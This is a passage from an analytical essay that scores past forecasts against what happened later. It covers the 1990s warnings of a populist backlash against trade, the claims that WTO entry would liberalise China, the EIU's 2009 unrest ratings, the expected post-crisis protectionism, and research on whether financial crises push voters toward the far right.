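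Events in Hungary and Poland, which had been seen as leading reformers in the 1990s, reopened the question. Viktor Orbán's party, Fidesz, won two thirds of the seats in Hungary in 2010, and Law and Justice won a majority in Poland in 2015. Both parties ran against the liberal elite that had managed the transition and undid some of its work. Orbán's government took over most of the private pension funds set up in the 1990s and put special taxes on banks and other industries with many foreign owners. Law and Justice taxed banks too and lowered the retirement age. These events could be read as the backlash Przeworski predicted, twenty years late.

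Przeworski's argument depends on the valley, the period when people vote against reform because they have suffered its losses and not yet seen its gains. Poland's output passed its 1989 level in about 1996 and grew every year after that, so by 2015 the country had been out of the valley for almost two decades. Hungary had recovered by about 2000. Before its 2010 election, it faced a new shock, the financial crisis, which forced it to borrow from the International Monetary Fund in 2008 and shrank its economy by more than 6% in 2009. Some Poles and Hungarians, especially in small towns, surely felt that the gains had gone to others, and a version of the theory about relative losers might fit them, but Przeworski's version was about a majority that was worse off than before.

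The J-curve also predicts that voters will reverse market reform, but most of it survived in both countries, including private ownership and open trade with the rest of the European Union. The two governments did far more damage to the constitutional courts and public broadcasting. The enrichment of businessmen close to Orbán looks more like Hellman's account of a small group of winners capturing the state, although Hellman expected competitive elections to restrain such people, and in Hungary an election gave them the opportunity.

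The J-curve forecast was therefore mostly right that a political reaction would occur and that voters would turn against reformers, since costs came first and reformers lost office. It was wrong about the size of the reaction, measured in policy, and about where it would occur, since reform stalled most where voters had least power. Calling the forecast late would leave it without a deadline, so any later setback in the region would count as a success.

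## 1993 to 2001: what experts expected trade opening to do to politics

While Eastern Europe was building markets, the rich democracies were opening their own further to trade. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) between the United States, Canada and Mexico took effect in January 1994. The World Trade Organization (WTO), which administers trade rules and settles disputes over them, began work a year later, and China joined it in December 2001. These steps prompted two sets of political forecasts. A few writers expected voters in rich countries to revolt against open markets. A larger and more powerful group, including most of the American foreign policy establishment, expected trade to weaken one-party rule in China.

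### Warnings for the rich democracies

In April 1994 the *London Review of Books* published "Why Fascism Is the Wave of the Future", an essay by the American military strategist Edward Luttwak. He accepted that lightly regulated capitalism produced the most growth, but worried that deregulation, global competition and office computers were eliminating trades and firms in a few years, when such changes had once taken generations. Few steelworkers could retrain as software writers, though their children could. He thought it mattered more that clerks and managers now faced the same insecurity. The median earnings of American men aged 45 to 54 with four years of higher education fell from a peak of about $55,000 in 1972 to $41,898 in 1992, in constant dollars.

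Luttwak thought neither main party had an answer to workers' insecurity. Conservatives praised family and community while recommending more of the competition that eroded them. The moderate left offered help to the poor, but these workers were not poor, and most still had jobs they wanted to keep. That left an opening for a "product-improved Fascist party", which would promise security to mainly white-collar workers by restraining companies and slowing globalisation. He added that such a party could do without racism. He was certain that other advanced economies would suffer the same insecurity, but did not say when the party would appear or how large it would be.

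He was largely right about the political opening and the programme that would fill it, since nationalist politicians later won office by promising to protect jobs from foreign competition. He was mostly wrong about which voters would support them. Manual workers and people without degrees moved furthest towards the nationalist right, while graduates in office jobs tended to move away from it. Hostility to immigrants, which he treated as optional, became the main appeal of most successful parties of this kind.

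Dani Rodrik gave his warning in *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?*, which the Institute for International Economics in Washington published in 1997. Owners of capital and highly skilled professionals can take their resources across borders, while less-skilled workers and most middle managers cannot. Economists at the time mostly asked whether imports reduced the demand for less-skilled labour. Rodrik argued that openness also makes these workers easier to replace, which hurts them even if nobody replaces them. An employer with a credible alternative abroad can make workers bear more of the cost of better conditions and more of the ups and downs in demand, and can concede less in wage bargaining.

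Rodrik described two other sources of tension. First, people care about how goods are made, so they object when, for example, child labour in Honduras displaces workers in South Carolina. Second, governments had kept public support for open trade by insuring people against its risks. Income transfers had grown most in very open countries such as Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands. But mobile capital is hard to tax, so this insurance was shrinking just as people needed more of it.

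Rodrik wrote that if governments handled these tensions badly, support for open markets could erode until a general return of protectionism became "a serious possibility". As a precedent, he had in mind the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson's conclusion that the inequality caused by globalisation before 1914 was partly responsible for the retreat from it between the wars. Rodrik gave no date and did not say who would benefit, though his examples of discontent included the Republican Patrick Buchanan, the billionaire Ross Perot, French strikers and Russian communists. He thought better social insurance could prevent a return to protectionism.

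The warning most people now remember came from the philosopher Richard Rorty in *Achieving Our Country* (1998), in a passage reprinted in Public Seminar's *Richard Rorty* (2019). Rorty expected union members and unskilled workers to realise "sooner or later" that their government was not even trying to stop wages from sinking or jobs from leaving. They would also realise that suburban office workers, afraid for their own jobs, would refuse to pay taxes to help them. Voters outside the suburbs would then look for "a strongman to vote for", who would promise to end the rule of bureaucrats, lawyers, bond salesmen and professors. The recent gains of Black and brown Americans and of gay people would probably disappear, and contempt for women would come back into fashion.

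No economist of the 1990s came as close as Rorty to describing Donald Trump's victory in 2016. He identified the voters, the kind of leader they would choose and the resentment of educated people that would help him win. He also expected the strongman to quickly make peace with the international super-rich, as Open Culture's *Philosopher Richard Rorty Chillingly Predicts the Results of the 2016 Election* notes. A reader of Luttwak's essay had objected that big business would never back a party promising secure jobs, but Rorty's scenario avoids this objection because the strongman breaks the promise. Rorty overstated how far social gains would be reversed, at least in Trump's first term. Same-sex marriage, which no American state allowed in 1998, became legal nationwide in 2015 and remained legal.

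Two years before the book, however, Rorty had published a different forecast in the *New York Times*. *Fraternity Reigns* (Rorty 1996) is written as if looking back from the end of the 21st century. Desperate people in the ghettos take up automatic weapons in 2014, the economy collapses, and a military dictatorship rules until a coalition of unions and churches topples it in 2044. No strongman is elected, and the people who revolt are the urban poor. The story is a fable, so it would be harsh to mark down its dates. But the same beliefs about inequality led Rorty to predict two quite different revolts and, according to Malecki and Voparil in *The Philosopher and His Country*, also a new civil war and a new feudalism. Readers in 1998 could not have known which prediction to prepare for, and in 2016 people online picked the one that fitted.

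In Rorty's fable about the collapse of democracy, Europe escapes because it already has full welfare states. Rodrik's argument about insurance similarly suggests that welfare protects support for trade. Sweden, Denmark and the Netherlands are good places to test these ideas. Anti-immigration parties won 21% of the vote in Denmark in 2015, 20.5% in Sweden in 2022 and 23.5% in the Netherlands in 2023, so generous welfare did not prevent a backlash. But none of the three countries turned against open trade. Welfare may have protected support for trade, which is all Rodrik claimed, while doing little to stop a revolt about something else. Democracy has also held up in Europe so far, with Hungary the main exception.

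### The theorem and the silence

Luttwak and Rorty wrote as outsiders to economics, but the idea that trade creates losers was standard textbook theory. In "Protection and Real Wages" (1941), Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson had proved that, under certain assumptions, trade lowers the real income of a country's relatively scarce factor of production. In a rich country that factor is less-skilled labour, which is relatively more abundant in the rest of the world.

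A small example shows why. Suppose a country makes clothing and machinery. A unit of clothing takes three hours of less-skilled work and one hour of skilled work, and a unit of machinery takes one hour of less-skilled work and three of skilled. Competition keeps each price equal to the cost of the labour, so if *w* is the hourly wage of the less skilled and *s* that of the skilled, then

$$3w + s = p_{\text{clothing}}, \qquad w + 3s = p_{\text{machinery}}$$

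If both goods sell for $40, both kinds of worker earn $10 an hour. Now imports push the price of clothing down to $36. Solving the equations again gives *w* = $8.50 and *s* = $10.50. Clothing is 10% cheaper, but less-skilled pay has fallen by 15%, so these workers are worse off even if they spend every dollar on clothing. Skilled workers are better off whatever they buy.

The theorem does badly as a literal forecast of votes. About three quarters of American adults over 25 had no bachelor's degree in 2000. If voters had followed their interests as the theorem defines them, hardly any rich democracy could have opened its markets, yet rich democracies spent fifty years doing so. In *Commerce and Coalitions* (1989), the political scientist Ronald Rogowski had used the theorem to predict which classes would take opposite sides over trade, but not when the conflict would start or who would win.

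How people vote after an economic shock also depends on whom they blame and which party takes up their cause. The loss may be too small to notice, and because the country as a whole gains, a government can compensate the losers if it chooses to. The theorem also assumes that workers move freely between industries, which spreads the loss over all less-skilled workers, from garment makers to cleaners. When workers stay put, the losses are concentrated in particular towns, and a forecaster cannot use a theory about classes to predict which ones.

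Mainstream economists in the 1990s accepted that trade created losers but thought the losses were modest. Rodrik reported in 1997 that, on the evidence, trade had played "a somewhat minor role" in American inequality and European unemployment. Paul Krugman estimated in 1995 that trade with developing countries had widened the gap between skilled and unskilled wages by about 3%. These were reasonable readings of the data then available. But American imports from China grew from about $46 billion in 1995 to about $365 billion in 2010, so estimates of trade's effects up to 1995 were a poor guide to its later effects.

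Experts mostly made no forecast of the political effects. Rodrik described a common view that complaints from unions and campaigners were old protectionism in a new form. In *Economists and Trump* (2016), he writes that he asked a well-known economist to endorse his 1997 book, and that the economist did not really disagree with the analysis but declined because it would provide "ammunition for the barbarians". *The Free Press*, which heard the same story from Rodrik, identifies the barbarians as politicians who campaigned against free trade, such as Buchanan and the Democratic congressman Richard Gephardt.

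Rodrik is the only source for this story, and he has not named the colleague. But he had already complained in his 1997 book, before anyone could know how things would turn out, that economists stressed the benefits of trade and overlooked the social tensions. In refusing, the colleague was also predicting that talking openly about the losers would strengthen the protectionists. Rodrik argued in 2016 that the reverse had happened, because economists lost the public's trust by being one-sided, just when they needed it. He may be right, but many voters who turned against trade had probably never listened to an economist, and the colleague's prediction has never been properly tested either.

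### What trade was supposed to do to China

Since 1980 the United States had charged China the same low tariffs as most countries, but this arrangement had to be renewed every year. In 2000 the administration asked Congress for permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), which would make those tariffs permanent and let American firms benefit from China's entry into the WTO.

President Bill Clinton made the political case for opening trade with China in a speech at Johns Hopkins University on 8 March 2000 (Clinton 2000, *Remarks at the Paul H. Nitze School of Advanced International Studies*). He said the Communist Party drew much of its power from state firms, which gave people their jobs, homes, schools and clinics. Foreign competition would shrink those firms and leave the Party with fewer ways to control people's lives. Cheaper phones and computers would spread information, and he compared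 China's efforts to control the internet to "trying to nail Jell-O to the wall". He also expected people who ran their own businesses to demand a greater say. In Shenyang, an industrial city, officials had allowed limited local voting after protests, and Clinton predicted that "sooner or later" they would find they could not take that freedom back.

Clinton hedged the forecast, saying that WTO membership would not create a free society overnight or guarantee political reform. He had admitted in remarks on the China debate on 1 March that nobody knew what China would be like in twenty years. But he also said that economic innovation and political empowerment would "inevitably go hand in hand".

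Some scholars made bolder predictions. In his 1996 article "The Short March", Henry Rowen of Stanford predicted that China would become a democracy around 2015, because its income would by then have reached a level at which other countries had usually become freer. He was still developing the argument in 2001, in *The Growth of Freedoms in China*. South Korea and Taiwan provided some evidence for the idea, since both had grown rich under authoritarian rule and then democratised, but they were small and depended on American protection.

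The doubters included Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations, who used something close to a base rate. At the hearing his committee published as *Giving the People's Republic of China Permanent MFN* (2000), he pointed out that China had already had normal trade relations for twenty years and that its leaders had been more open to reform fifteen years earlier. The dissident Wei Jingsheng, who had spent nineteen years in Chinese prisons and camps, told the committee that "trade and politics are two different matters". He also thought that WTO entry might bring down the Chinese economy.

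Bruce Dickson, a China specialist at George Washington University, wrote in the *Taipei Times* in October 2000 that rapid political change was unlikely. He thought the short-run threat to China's leaders would come from people who wanted protection from economic disruption, not from people who wanted democracy. He also warned that promoting trade as a way to transform China's political system would make its leaders warier of cooperating. Forecasts of political change can defeat themselves in this way, since a ruling party that hears the internet will undo it has good reason to control the internet.

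In *Future Shock*, a February 2001 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Pei expected China's entry to the WTO to increase social and political strain at first, and was not sure that the government could cope. He thought its leaders would most likely stick together, repress dissent and improvise, which might give them three to five years. He considered the existing system unsustainable, and thought that after perhaps a decade the loss of economic control could force political reform. Gordon Chang went much further in *The Coming Collapse of China* (2001), predicting that the regime would fall within five years, or perhaps ten.

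### What happened in China

The first changes Clinton predicted in China happened. State employers shed tens of millions of workers, private business grew enormously, and the number of internet users rose from about 22 million at the end of 2000 to more than 1.1 billion in 2024. But economic independence did not lead to political power, as he had also predicted it would. The Communist Party filtered the internet, recruited entrepreneurs as members and did not extend local elections to higher levels of government.

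Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, has classed China as "Not Free" in every annual survey since 2000. China's score out of 100 fell from 15 in the 2017 edition to 9 in the 2025 edition. In March 2018 the national legislature abolished the two-term limit on the presidency by 2,958 votes to 2, and Xi Jinping still led the country in late 2026. Clinton had quoted the Hong Kong democrat Martin Lee in support of the trade deal. In 2021 a Hong Kong court gave Lee a suspended prison sentence over an unauthorised march.

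Dickson's forecast was the most accurate. In spring 2002, laid-off workers in the north-eastern cities of Daqing and Liaoyang held large protests, mainly over severance pay, pensions and corruption, and the government responded with both payments and arrests. Pei was right about repression and strain, but underestimated how long this approach would work. Wei and Helms were right that trade would not bring freedom, but Wei's economic forecast was badly wrong, because China's output grew by about 10% a year in the decade after it joined the WTO. That growth probably helped the Party survive, so some pessimists drew the right political conclusion from a mistaken economic forecast.

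Clinton can reasonably be defended. In *Could Chinese Integration into the World Trading System Have Led To Democracy*, a contributor to the International Economic Law and Policy Blog argues that Clinton offered a hope, not a guarantee, and that after the attacks of September 2001 the United States pressed China less on such matters than it otherwise would have. He finds it hard to imagine that China would be freer today if it had stayed outside the WTO. Tan's *How the WTO Changed China* also finds the new story of total failure too simple. Clinton did say that entry would move China further in the right direction than rejection would, and nobody can check that comparison. But when he said "inevitably", he was predicting what would happen in China, and that prediction failed.

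| Part of the forecast | Revolt in rich democracies | Liberalisation in China | Doubts about liberalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurrence | Right | Right about economic change, wrong about political opening | Right that no early opening would follow |
| Direction | Right in the two warnings that named the nationalist right; one left it open | Wrong: control tightened | Right to expect repression |
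| Size | No estimate of votes or tariffs | "Profound" change, which did not come | Often exaggerated the danger to the regime |
| Timing | No date outside a work of fiction | The one clear date, 2015, failed | Right about the first years, too early about later trouble |
| Place | Right about the United States, too hopeful about European welfare states | Local voting did not spread upwards | Right about laid-off industrial workers |
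| Duration | No forecast outside the fiction | Wrong that freedom, once released, could not be reversed | Wrong that the system could not last |

### Whose forecasts counted

Governments paid some attention to the warnings about rich countries. According to the publisher's notice for *Has Globalization Gone Too Far?*, Clinton read Rodrik's book and drew on it for the trade passages of his State of the Union message in January 1998. But the warnings included no dates, and the economy did well in the years that followed. American unemployment fell to 4% in 2000 and pay was rising even for low-paid workers, so anyone checking Luttwak's or Rodrik's warnings that year would have seen little sign of a revolt. Rorty's tone also counted against him. A *New York Times* reviewer accused him of "intellectual bullying", and a review from the Hoover Institution treated his fable as left-wing science fiction.

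Optimists about trade with China had influential allies. *China's WTO Accession and Permanent Normal Trade Relations*, the testimony of Clinton's trade representative (Barshefsky 2000), listed every living former secretary of state and 47 state and territorial governors among the supporters of PNTR, and business groups also wanted it. Dickson explained why democracy became so prominent in a campaign about commerce. Some State Department officials wanted to say simply that the deal was good for American business, but colleagues overruled them because Congress distrusted China and critics already accused Clinton of putting profit above principle. The administration therefore had a political motive to predict that trade would change China, which is a good reason to discount its forecast. But the belief outlasted the campaign, and *The New Republic*'s *Trade Barrier* describes President George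 W. Bush saying much the same thing nearly every time he was asked about China.

Clinton also predicted in his March speech that "for the first time, we'll be able to export products without exporting jobs." According to ITIF's *Why Did the US Pass China PNTR?*, a critical 2026 retrospective from a Washington think tank that favours industrial policy, senators hardly discussed whether American firms might move production to China and ship the goods home. Senator Kit Bond of Missouri expected jobs at a compressor plant in the town of Ava to double, but the plant's owner, Copeland, went on to open three factories in China. Trade unions opposed the bill over jobs, but nearly all the opposition in the Senate concerned human rights in China. The Senate passed the bill by 83 votes to 15, after a debate about politics in China in which senators said very little about politics in American towns like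 Ava.

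## 2008 to 2015: forecasts after the financial crisis

The voters' revolt that Luttwak, Rodrik and Rorty had feared in the 1990s had still not reached most rich countries when a banking crisis brought a different shock. American house prices had been falling since 2006, lenders that had bet on mortgages ran short of money, and the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed in September 2008. Credit became scarce around the world, and the worst recession since the 1930s followed. Almost everyone who tried to predict the political effects looked to the 1930s, when a slump set off tariff wars and helped Hitler to power. They mainly asked whether governments would fall, countries would close their markets and voters would move to the extremes.

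### Warnings of unrest

On 12 February 2009 Dennis Blair, the new American director of national intelligence, told a Senate committee that the economic crisis was the country's main near-term security concern. His *Annual Threat Assessment of the Intelligence Community* (Blair, 2009) cited statistical models showing that economic crises raised the risk of "regime-threatening instability" if they lasted one to two years. Blair thought much of Latin America, the former Soviet Union and sub-Saharan Africa lacked the reserves or credit to cope.

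Blair's warning is hard to score because he gave no probability. A rise in risk from 1% to 2% would make it true. He thought milder outcomes were most likely, with economic nationalism growing and allies struggling to meet their defence and humanitarian commitments. He was right about defence, since NATO's European members cut their military spending in real terms for several years.

The Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a sister company of *The Economist* that sells country forecasts, predicted in March 2009 that unrest would disrupt economies and bring down governments over the next two years. Its press release, *Social protest likely to topple governments as economies founder* (20 March 2009), rated 95 of 165 countries at high or very high risk, 53 at moderate risk and 17 at low risk.

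*Governments under pressure* (2009), an EIU article reposted by Gipfelsoli, explains that the ratings came from an index of 15 indicators. Twelve measured underlying vulnerability, including inequality, ethnic divisions, trust in institutions, past unrest, unrest in neighbouring countries and the type of regime. The other three measured economic distress: the level of development, growth in GDP per head, and unemployment. Scores ran from 1.2 for Norway to 8.8 for Zimbabwe.

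Old weaknesses such as inequality change slowly, and the same index put only 35 countries at high or very high risk on the 2007 figures. The other 60 joined them mainly because growth fell and unemployment rose. The EIU therefore assumed that a recession is enough to turn an old weakness into a serious threat to a government. Alasdair Ross, who edited the full report, defended its tone by arguing that complacency was far more dangerous than exaggeration. A forecaster who believes this will accept many false alarms to avoid one miss, which may suit clients with staff and factories abroad but makes the forecasts poorly calibrated.

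### How the EIU's ranking performed

By 20 March 2011, coups or uprisings had removed the governments of three of the 95 countries. Soldiers in Honduras flew President Manuel Zelaya out of the country in June 2009. Soldiers in Niger overthrew Mamadou Tandja in February 2010, after he had extended his own term, and crowds in Kyrgyzstan drove out Kurmanbek Bakiyev that April. Guinea would be a fourth if one counts the change of junta leader after an aide shot Moussa Dadis Camara in December 2009.

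Two of the 70 countries that the EIU thought safer, Tunisia and Egypt, lost their governments in this way. About 3% of governments fell in each group, so the ranking did not separate those that fell from those that survived. Madagascar's president had also given up power under pressure from the army three days before the press release, and the EIU had ranked the country 122nd. If "high risk" had meant even a one in ten chance of being overthrown, nine or ten of the 95 governments in that group should have fallen.

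The total of three overthrows in 2009 and 2010 was also close to normal. In 2007 and 2008, soldiers had seized power in Mauritania and Guinea and had backed an emergency government in Bangladesh. The crisis did not clearly cause the three later overthrows either. Those in Honduras and Niger followed disputes over whether the president could stay in office. Economic hardship was a central grievance only in Kyrgyzstan, where the government had sharply raised heating and electricity prices. Each of the three regions Blair had identified as vulnerable had one overthrow, but coups were already more common there than in most of the world.

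This count is harsh on the EIU in one respect. Its index measured the risk of unrest that seriously threatened a government, whether or not the government fell, and unrest was common. Greece, ranked 70th, had years of strikes and riots. Iranians protested in huge numbers in June 2009 after a disputed election. The press release had described Iran as outside the high-risk category, although its table ranked Iran 74th, among the 95. Counting fallen governments more loosely would not help much, because parliaments remove governments in good years too. Four days after the press release, for example, the government of the Czech Republic, one of the 17 countries rated low risk, lost a confidence vote.

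The ranking did worst in the Arab world, where mass protests spread from Tunisia in the winter of 2010–11:

| Country | Rank of 165 (1 = most at risk) | Score | EIU rating | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yemen | 78 | 6.1 | High | President Saleh gave up power in February 2012 |
| Syria | 93 | 5.8 | High | Civil war |
| Bahrain | 98 | 5.5 | Moderate | Government crushed the protests in March 2011 |
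| Egypt | 105 | 5.4 | Moderate | President Mubarak resigned in February 2011 |
| Tunisia | 134 | 4.6 | Moderate | President Ben Ali fled in January 2011 |
| Libya | 137 | 4.3 | Moderate | Civil war; Gaddafi lost power in August 2011 |

Five of the six were in the calmer half of the table, and four were outside the 95. Tunisia had the same score as the United Kingdom, and Egypt was only four places riskier than the United States. These low risk scores were probably caused by the indicator for regime type. The EIU's analysts noted that dictatorships had historically been even less prone to instability than full democracies, and that regimes in between were the most prone. That base rate was reasonable, but a dictatorship can look stable for decades because people are afraid to protest, then become very unstable once they see others protesting.

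The EIU did list contagion among its four reasons for alarm and pointed out that modern communications could spread unrest far beyond a country's neighbours. Protest then spread this way from countries the index had rated as fairly safe.

The financial crisis does not fully explain the uprisings. Egypt's economy grew by about 5% a year in 2009 and 2010, and Tunisia's by about 3%. Slower European demand hurt Tunisian exports and tourism, and world food prices reached a record in early 2011, which mattered in countries that import much of their grain. But Tunisians and Egyptians had complained for years about police violence, corruption, ageing rulers and the lack of jobs for graduates, and in Bahrain the Shia majority wanted political rights under a Sunni monarchy. The uprisings are therefore weak evidence about whether recessions bring down governments. They are still a fair test of the index,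 because twelve of its fifteen indicators were meant to identify fragile states regardless of what set off the unrest.

Blair's warning depended on the crisis lasting one to two years, which it did in some places but not others. Most emerging economies recovered in 2010, but the rich economies did not recover properly. The EIU had put a 30% chance on a depression in which rich economies' growth would average less than 1% a year from 2009 to 2013, and the actual average was slightly below 1%. Yet no rich democracy came close to losing its regime to street protest. The closest Europe came to a change of regime began when Orbán won Hungary's 2010 election. The EIU had named Hungary as a possible flashpoint, but its index measured threats from outside parliament, and in Hungary the government itself damaged democracy.

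### The trade barriers that did not come

Blair also warned that governments might try to protect their exporters and so set off a wave of protectionism. The leaders of the G20, a group of the largest economies, shared this fear and promised in November 2008 to raise no new trade barriers for twelve months. Rodrik, who had warned in 1997 of a general return to protectionism, wrote in October 2009 that governments had imposed remarkably few barriers, even though protectionism normally thrives in hard times (*The Myth of Rising Protectionism*, 2009).

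Two economists, Chad Bown at the World Bank and Meredith Crowley at the Chicago branch of the American central bank, later measured how surprising this was in *Import protection, business cycles, and exchange rates* (2013). They counted the imported products on which the United States, the European Union, Australia, Canada and South Korea opened investigations that could lead to new "temporary" barriers. Most such barriers are antidumping duties, which a country can charge on goods that foreign firms sell unfairly cheaply. Rich countries rely on them because WTO rules limit their ordinary tariffs.

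From 1988 until the crisis, the five economies targeted more products when unemployment at home was rising, when their currency was strong and when the exporting country was doing badly. A typical (one standard deviation) worsening in unemployment went with a 52% increase in the number of products targeted in the next quarter. Bown and Crowley then fed the actual economic data for late 2008 to the end of 2010 into equations fitted only to earlier years. The result shows what a well-informed economist would have expected in 2008 with perfect knowledge of how bad the recession would be. It is not a forecast, because they calculated it afterwards.

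| | Products predicted | Products actually targeted | Predicted share of non-oil imports (upper limit) | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,558 | 94 | 15.4% | 0.9% |
| European Union | 623 | 84 | 14.0% | 1.9% |

The Americans targeted about a sixteenth of the predicted number of products, and the Europeans between a seventh and an eighth. Commentators often quote predictions that about 15% of imports would be targeted, but these are less solid. Bown and Crowley calculated the American figure by multiplying 1,558 products by $133 million, the average value of the products the United States actually targeted, and dividing by total non-oil imports of $1.34 trillion. But the average product in their sample was worth only $30 million a year. With that value, the predicted share falls to about 3.5%, which is still four times the actual share but a much smaller error.

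The equations had also been less reliable before the crisis than they look. Bown and Crowley fitted them to American data up to 2000 and predicted 989 products for the period from 2001 to mid-2003, against an actual total of 1,209. The totals were close only because President George W. Bush's administration opened one large case on steel in June 2001. That case accounted for most of the 918 products that fell in a single quarter, while the other nine quarters had only 291 between them. The decision to open it was political and could not have been predicted from unemployment and exchange rates.

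The one clear change in behaviour that Bown and Crowley found during the crisis was that governments stopped tending to impose more new barriers on partners whose economies were struggling. Before the crisis, an extra percentage point of growth in the exporting country was associated with about 12% fewer new barriers. Because nearly every partner was struggling during the crisis, the change had a large effect. The dollar and the euro also weakened for much of 2009 and 2010, which made imports more expensive without any tariff. The link between new barriers and unemployment at home did not clearly change. Controlling for import growth made little difference, which suggests that the collapse in imports does not explain the results, even though a government must show that imports are hurting its industry before it can impose these duties.

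The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Great Recession and Trade Protectionism* offers broader explanations: WTO rules, the G20 promise, firms whose supply chains now crossed borders, and the memory of the 1930s. WTO rules cannot be the full explanation, since the same rules applied from 1995 to 2008, when the five economies behaved as the equations implied. The explanations based on global firms and memory are plausible but hard to test. Governments also had other ways to fight the slump, such as cutting interest rates and spending more, which countries on the gold standard in the early 1930s did not have.

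The fear of protectionism may have prevented it, since the G20 made its promise within weeks of the crash and the WTO and the World Bank began to monitor new barriers. It is less clear whether these steps made a difference, because governments have broken many such promises and the restraint lasted longer than the promised twelve months. The warnings probably helped, but nobody has measured how much.

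The United States imposed large tariffs in 2018, a decade after the crisis, and again in 2025, when unemployment was around 4%. Equations that link protection to unemployment would have wrongly predicted a large rise in protection in 2009 and failed to predict the 2018 tariffs.

### Punishing whoever was in office

Many people expected voters to blame capitalism for the crash and move left, while others expected hard times to make them more conservative. In *Elections in hard times*, an essay published by the British think tank IPPR, the American political scientist Larry Bartels found little sign of either. He studied 31 parliamentary elections between 2007 and early 2011 in OECD countries, most of them rich. Governments gained votes after presiding over growth and lost them after presiding over recession. The expected difference in vote share between the best and worst economies was almost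 23 percentage points. Bartels estimated that a government needed growth of about 4% a year to keep its share, more than most rich countries had managed even before the crisis.

Spain's socialist government faced voters in March 2008, just before the recession, and its vote rose slightly. Portugal's socialist government faced voters in September 2009, just after the worst of the recession, and lost its majority. In 21 elections between mid-2008 and mid-2011, ten left-of-centre governments lost an average of 7.7 points and seven right-of-centre ones lost 3.5. The gap came from collapses in the left's vote in Hungary and Ireland, where austerity and scandals had added to the effects of the recession. Without those two countries, the left's average loss was 3.6 points.

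Bartels counted Ireland's government as left-wing, though its main party, Fianna Fáil, is usually placed in the centre or on the centre-right. If Ireland is moved to the right-wing group, the left lost an average of 5.9 points and the right 6.1, so his conclusion still holds. Four centrist coalitions lost the most, averaging 12.7 points. ThinkProgress' *The Comparative Politics Of The Great Recession* quotes his summary of the underlying paper, which covered 26 countries. It adds that governments that spent on economic stimulus did better.

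In 2012, Bartels also expected Barack Obama to win almost exactly 50% of the vote if the American economy grew by 2% up to the election. It grew slightly faster and Obama won 51.1%. Bartels expected the British prime minister, David Cameron, to do very well at the next election if the economy recovered and to lose office if it did not. Britain grew by about 3% in 2014, and Cameron won a majority in 2015. But his party's vote rose by less than a point, and its coalition partner, the Liberal Democrats, fell from 23% to 8%. A forecast based on growth would have predicted the coalition's combined vote poorly.

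According to the Washington Monthly, the political scientist Lawrence Broz found that voters and governments in OECD countries usually moved left after banking crises since 1973. He also found that the governments in power before those crises were more often right-wing than average. If so, voting against incumbents would produce a shift to the left even if voters' beliefs did not change.

In *Economic Downturns and Political Competition Since the 1870s*, Johannes Lindvall (2017) explains the conflicting results by how long a downturn lasts, using data on heads of government in 27 democracies over more than 140 years. In a short downturn, with only one year of falling consumption, most middle-income voters keep their jobs and worry that helping the unemployed will raise their taxes, so the right gains. A longer downturn affects many more people. In rich countries since 1960, unemployment rose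 by an average of 0.6 points in the first year of a downturn, 4.1 points by the third and 9 points by the fourth. Long downturns hurt governments of the left and right about equally, and only those that were both long and deep made a move to the left more likely. Forecasters in 2009 did not have this explanation, and to use it they would have needed to know how long the slump would last in each country.

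As late as 2014, a University of Oxford description of the book *Mass Politics in Tough Times* called voters' response "extraordinarily muted". That was fair for most countries, but not for some parties. In 2013, a contributor to the Comparative Politics Newsletter had warned that socialist parties that accepted austerity against their supporters' wishes, such as those in Greece and Italy, might never recover. Greece's socialist party, Pasok, fell from 44% of the vote in 2009 to 12% in 2012 and under 5% in January 2015.

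### What the 1930s suggested about extremists

After the crisis, the usual comparison was with Germany in the 1930s, but one country is a poor basis for a forecast. *Political Extremism in the 1920s and 1930s* (de Bromhead, Eichengreen and O'Rourke, 2013) covers 171 elections in 28 countries between the world wars. It measures support for parties that wanted to overthrow the political system, mainly fascists on the right and communists on the left. The average vote for such parties was under 4% at the last election before the Depression and almost 11% at the highest point after it. Comparing an ordinary election with a peak exaggerates the rise, but the fascists clearly gained more than the communists.

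Extreme-right parties gained where growth had been poor for three years or more, but one bad year made little difference. Communist parties did not make similar gains, perhaps because Moscow had ordered them to treat social democrats as their main enemy, which ruled out alliances that might have won them more votes.

How much the fascist vote rose after 1929 depended heavily on a country's history. It rose by about 2.5 percentage points in countries that had won the First World War or stayed neutral, and by more than 8 points in those that had lost, even excluding Germany. In countries that had been democratic before 1914, it rose by less than 1.5 points. Rules that required parties to win a high share of the vote to enter parliament also held extremists back.

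The economy explained only part of these gains. In Germany, three-year economic growth fell from 18% in 1928 to -16% in 1932. The estimates imply that a slump this deep would add about 5 points to the fascist vote, or about 8 in a country without an older democratic tradition. The extreme-right vote rose by about 40 points. Someone who knew these results in 1929 and foresaw the Depression would have correctly predicted a rise in the extreme-right vote, but not a Nazi government.

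In a 2012 VoxEU column, the same researchers wrote that the danger of extremism was greatest in young democracies, in countries that already had extreme-right parties, in those with low electoral thresholds and, above all, where a depression was allowed to persist. Greece met all these conditions. It had been a democracy since 1974, its electoral threshold was 3%, and it lost about a quarter of its output. The neo-Nazi party Golden Dawn rose from 0.3% of the vote in 2009 to 7% in 2012. Spain and Portugal were also young democracies with long slumps, but they had no sizeable extreme-right party, and none broke through there before 2018.

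The list works less well for parties that oppose immigration and the establishment but do not want to abolish democracy. Such parties grew quickly in Sweden and the Netherlands, which are old democracies where the slump was far milder. Electoral thresholds did more to keep these parties out of parliament than to stop their growth. The Alternative for Germany (AfD) won 4.7% in 2013, just short of the 5% it needed, and entered parliament four years later with 12.6%.

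### The far right after financial crises

*Going to Extremes* (2015), by Manuel Funke, Moritz Schularick and Christoph Trebesch, economists in Germany, combines data on 827 general elections and 103 banking crises in 20 rich democracies between 1870 and 2014. Its far-right category, which the economists could define only from 1919, includes fascists as well as newer populist parties such as the UK Independence Party (UKIP).

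The far right averaged about 6% of the vote in the five years before a financial crisis and about 10% in the five years after. Allowing for growth and inflation, the estimated effect of a crisis is a relative increase of about 30% in the far-right vote within five years, so a party on 10% would reach 13%. The far left did not gain in the same way. The far right made similar gains after the Scandinavian banking crises of around 1990, and the result holds when the 1930s and the years after 2008 are excluded.

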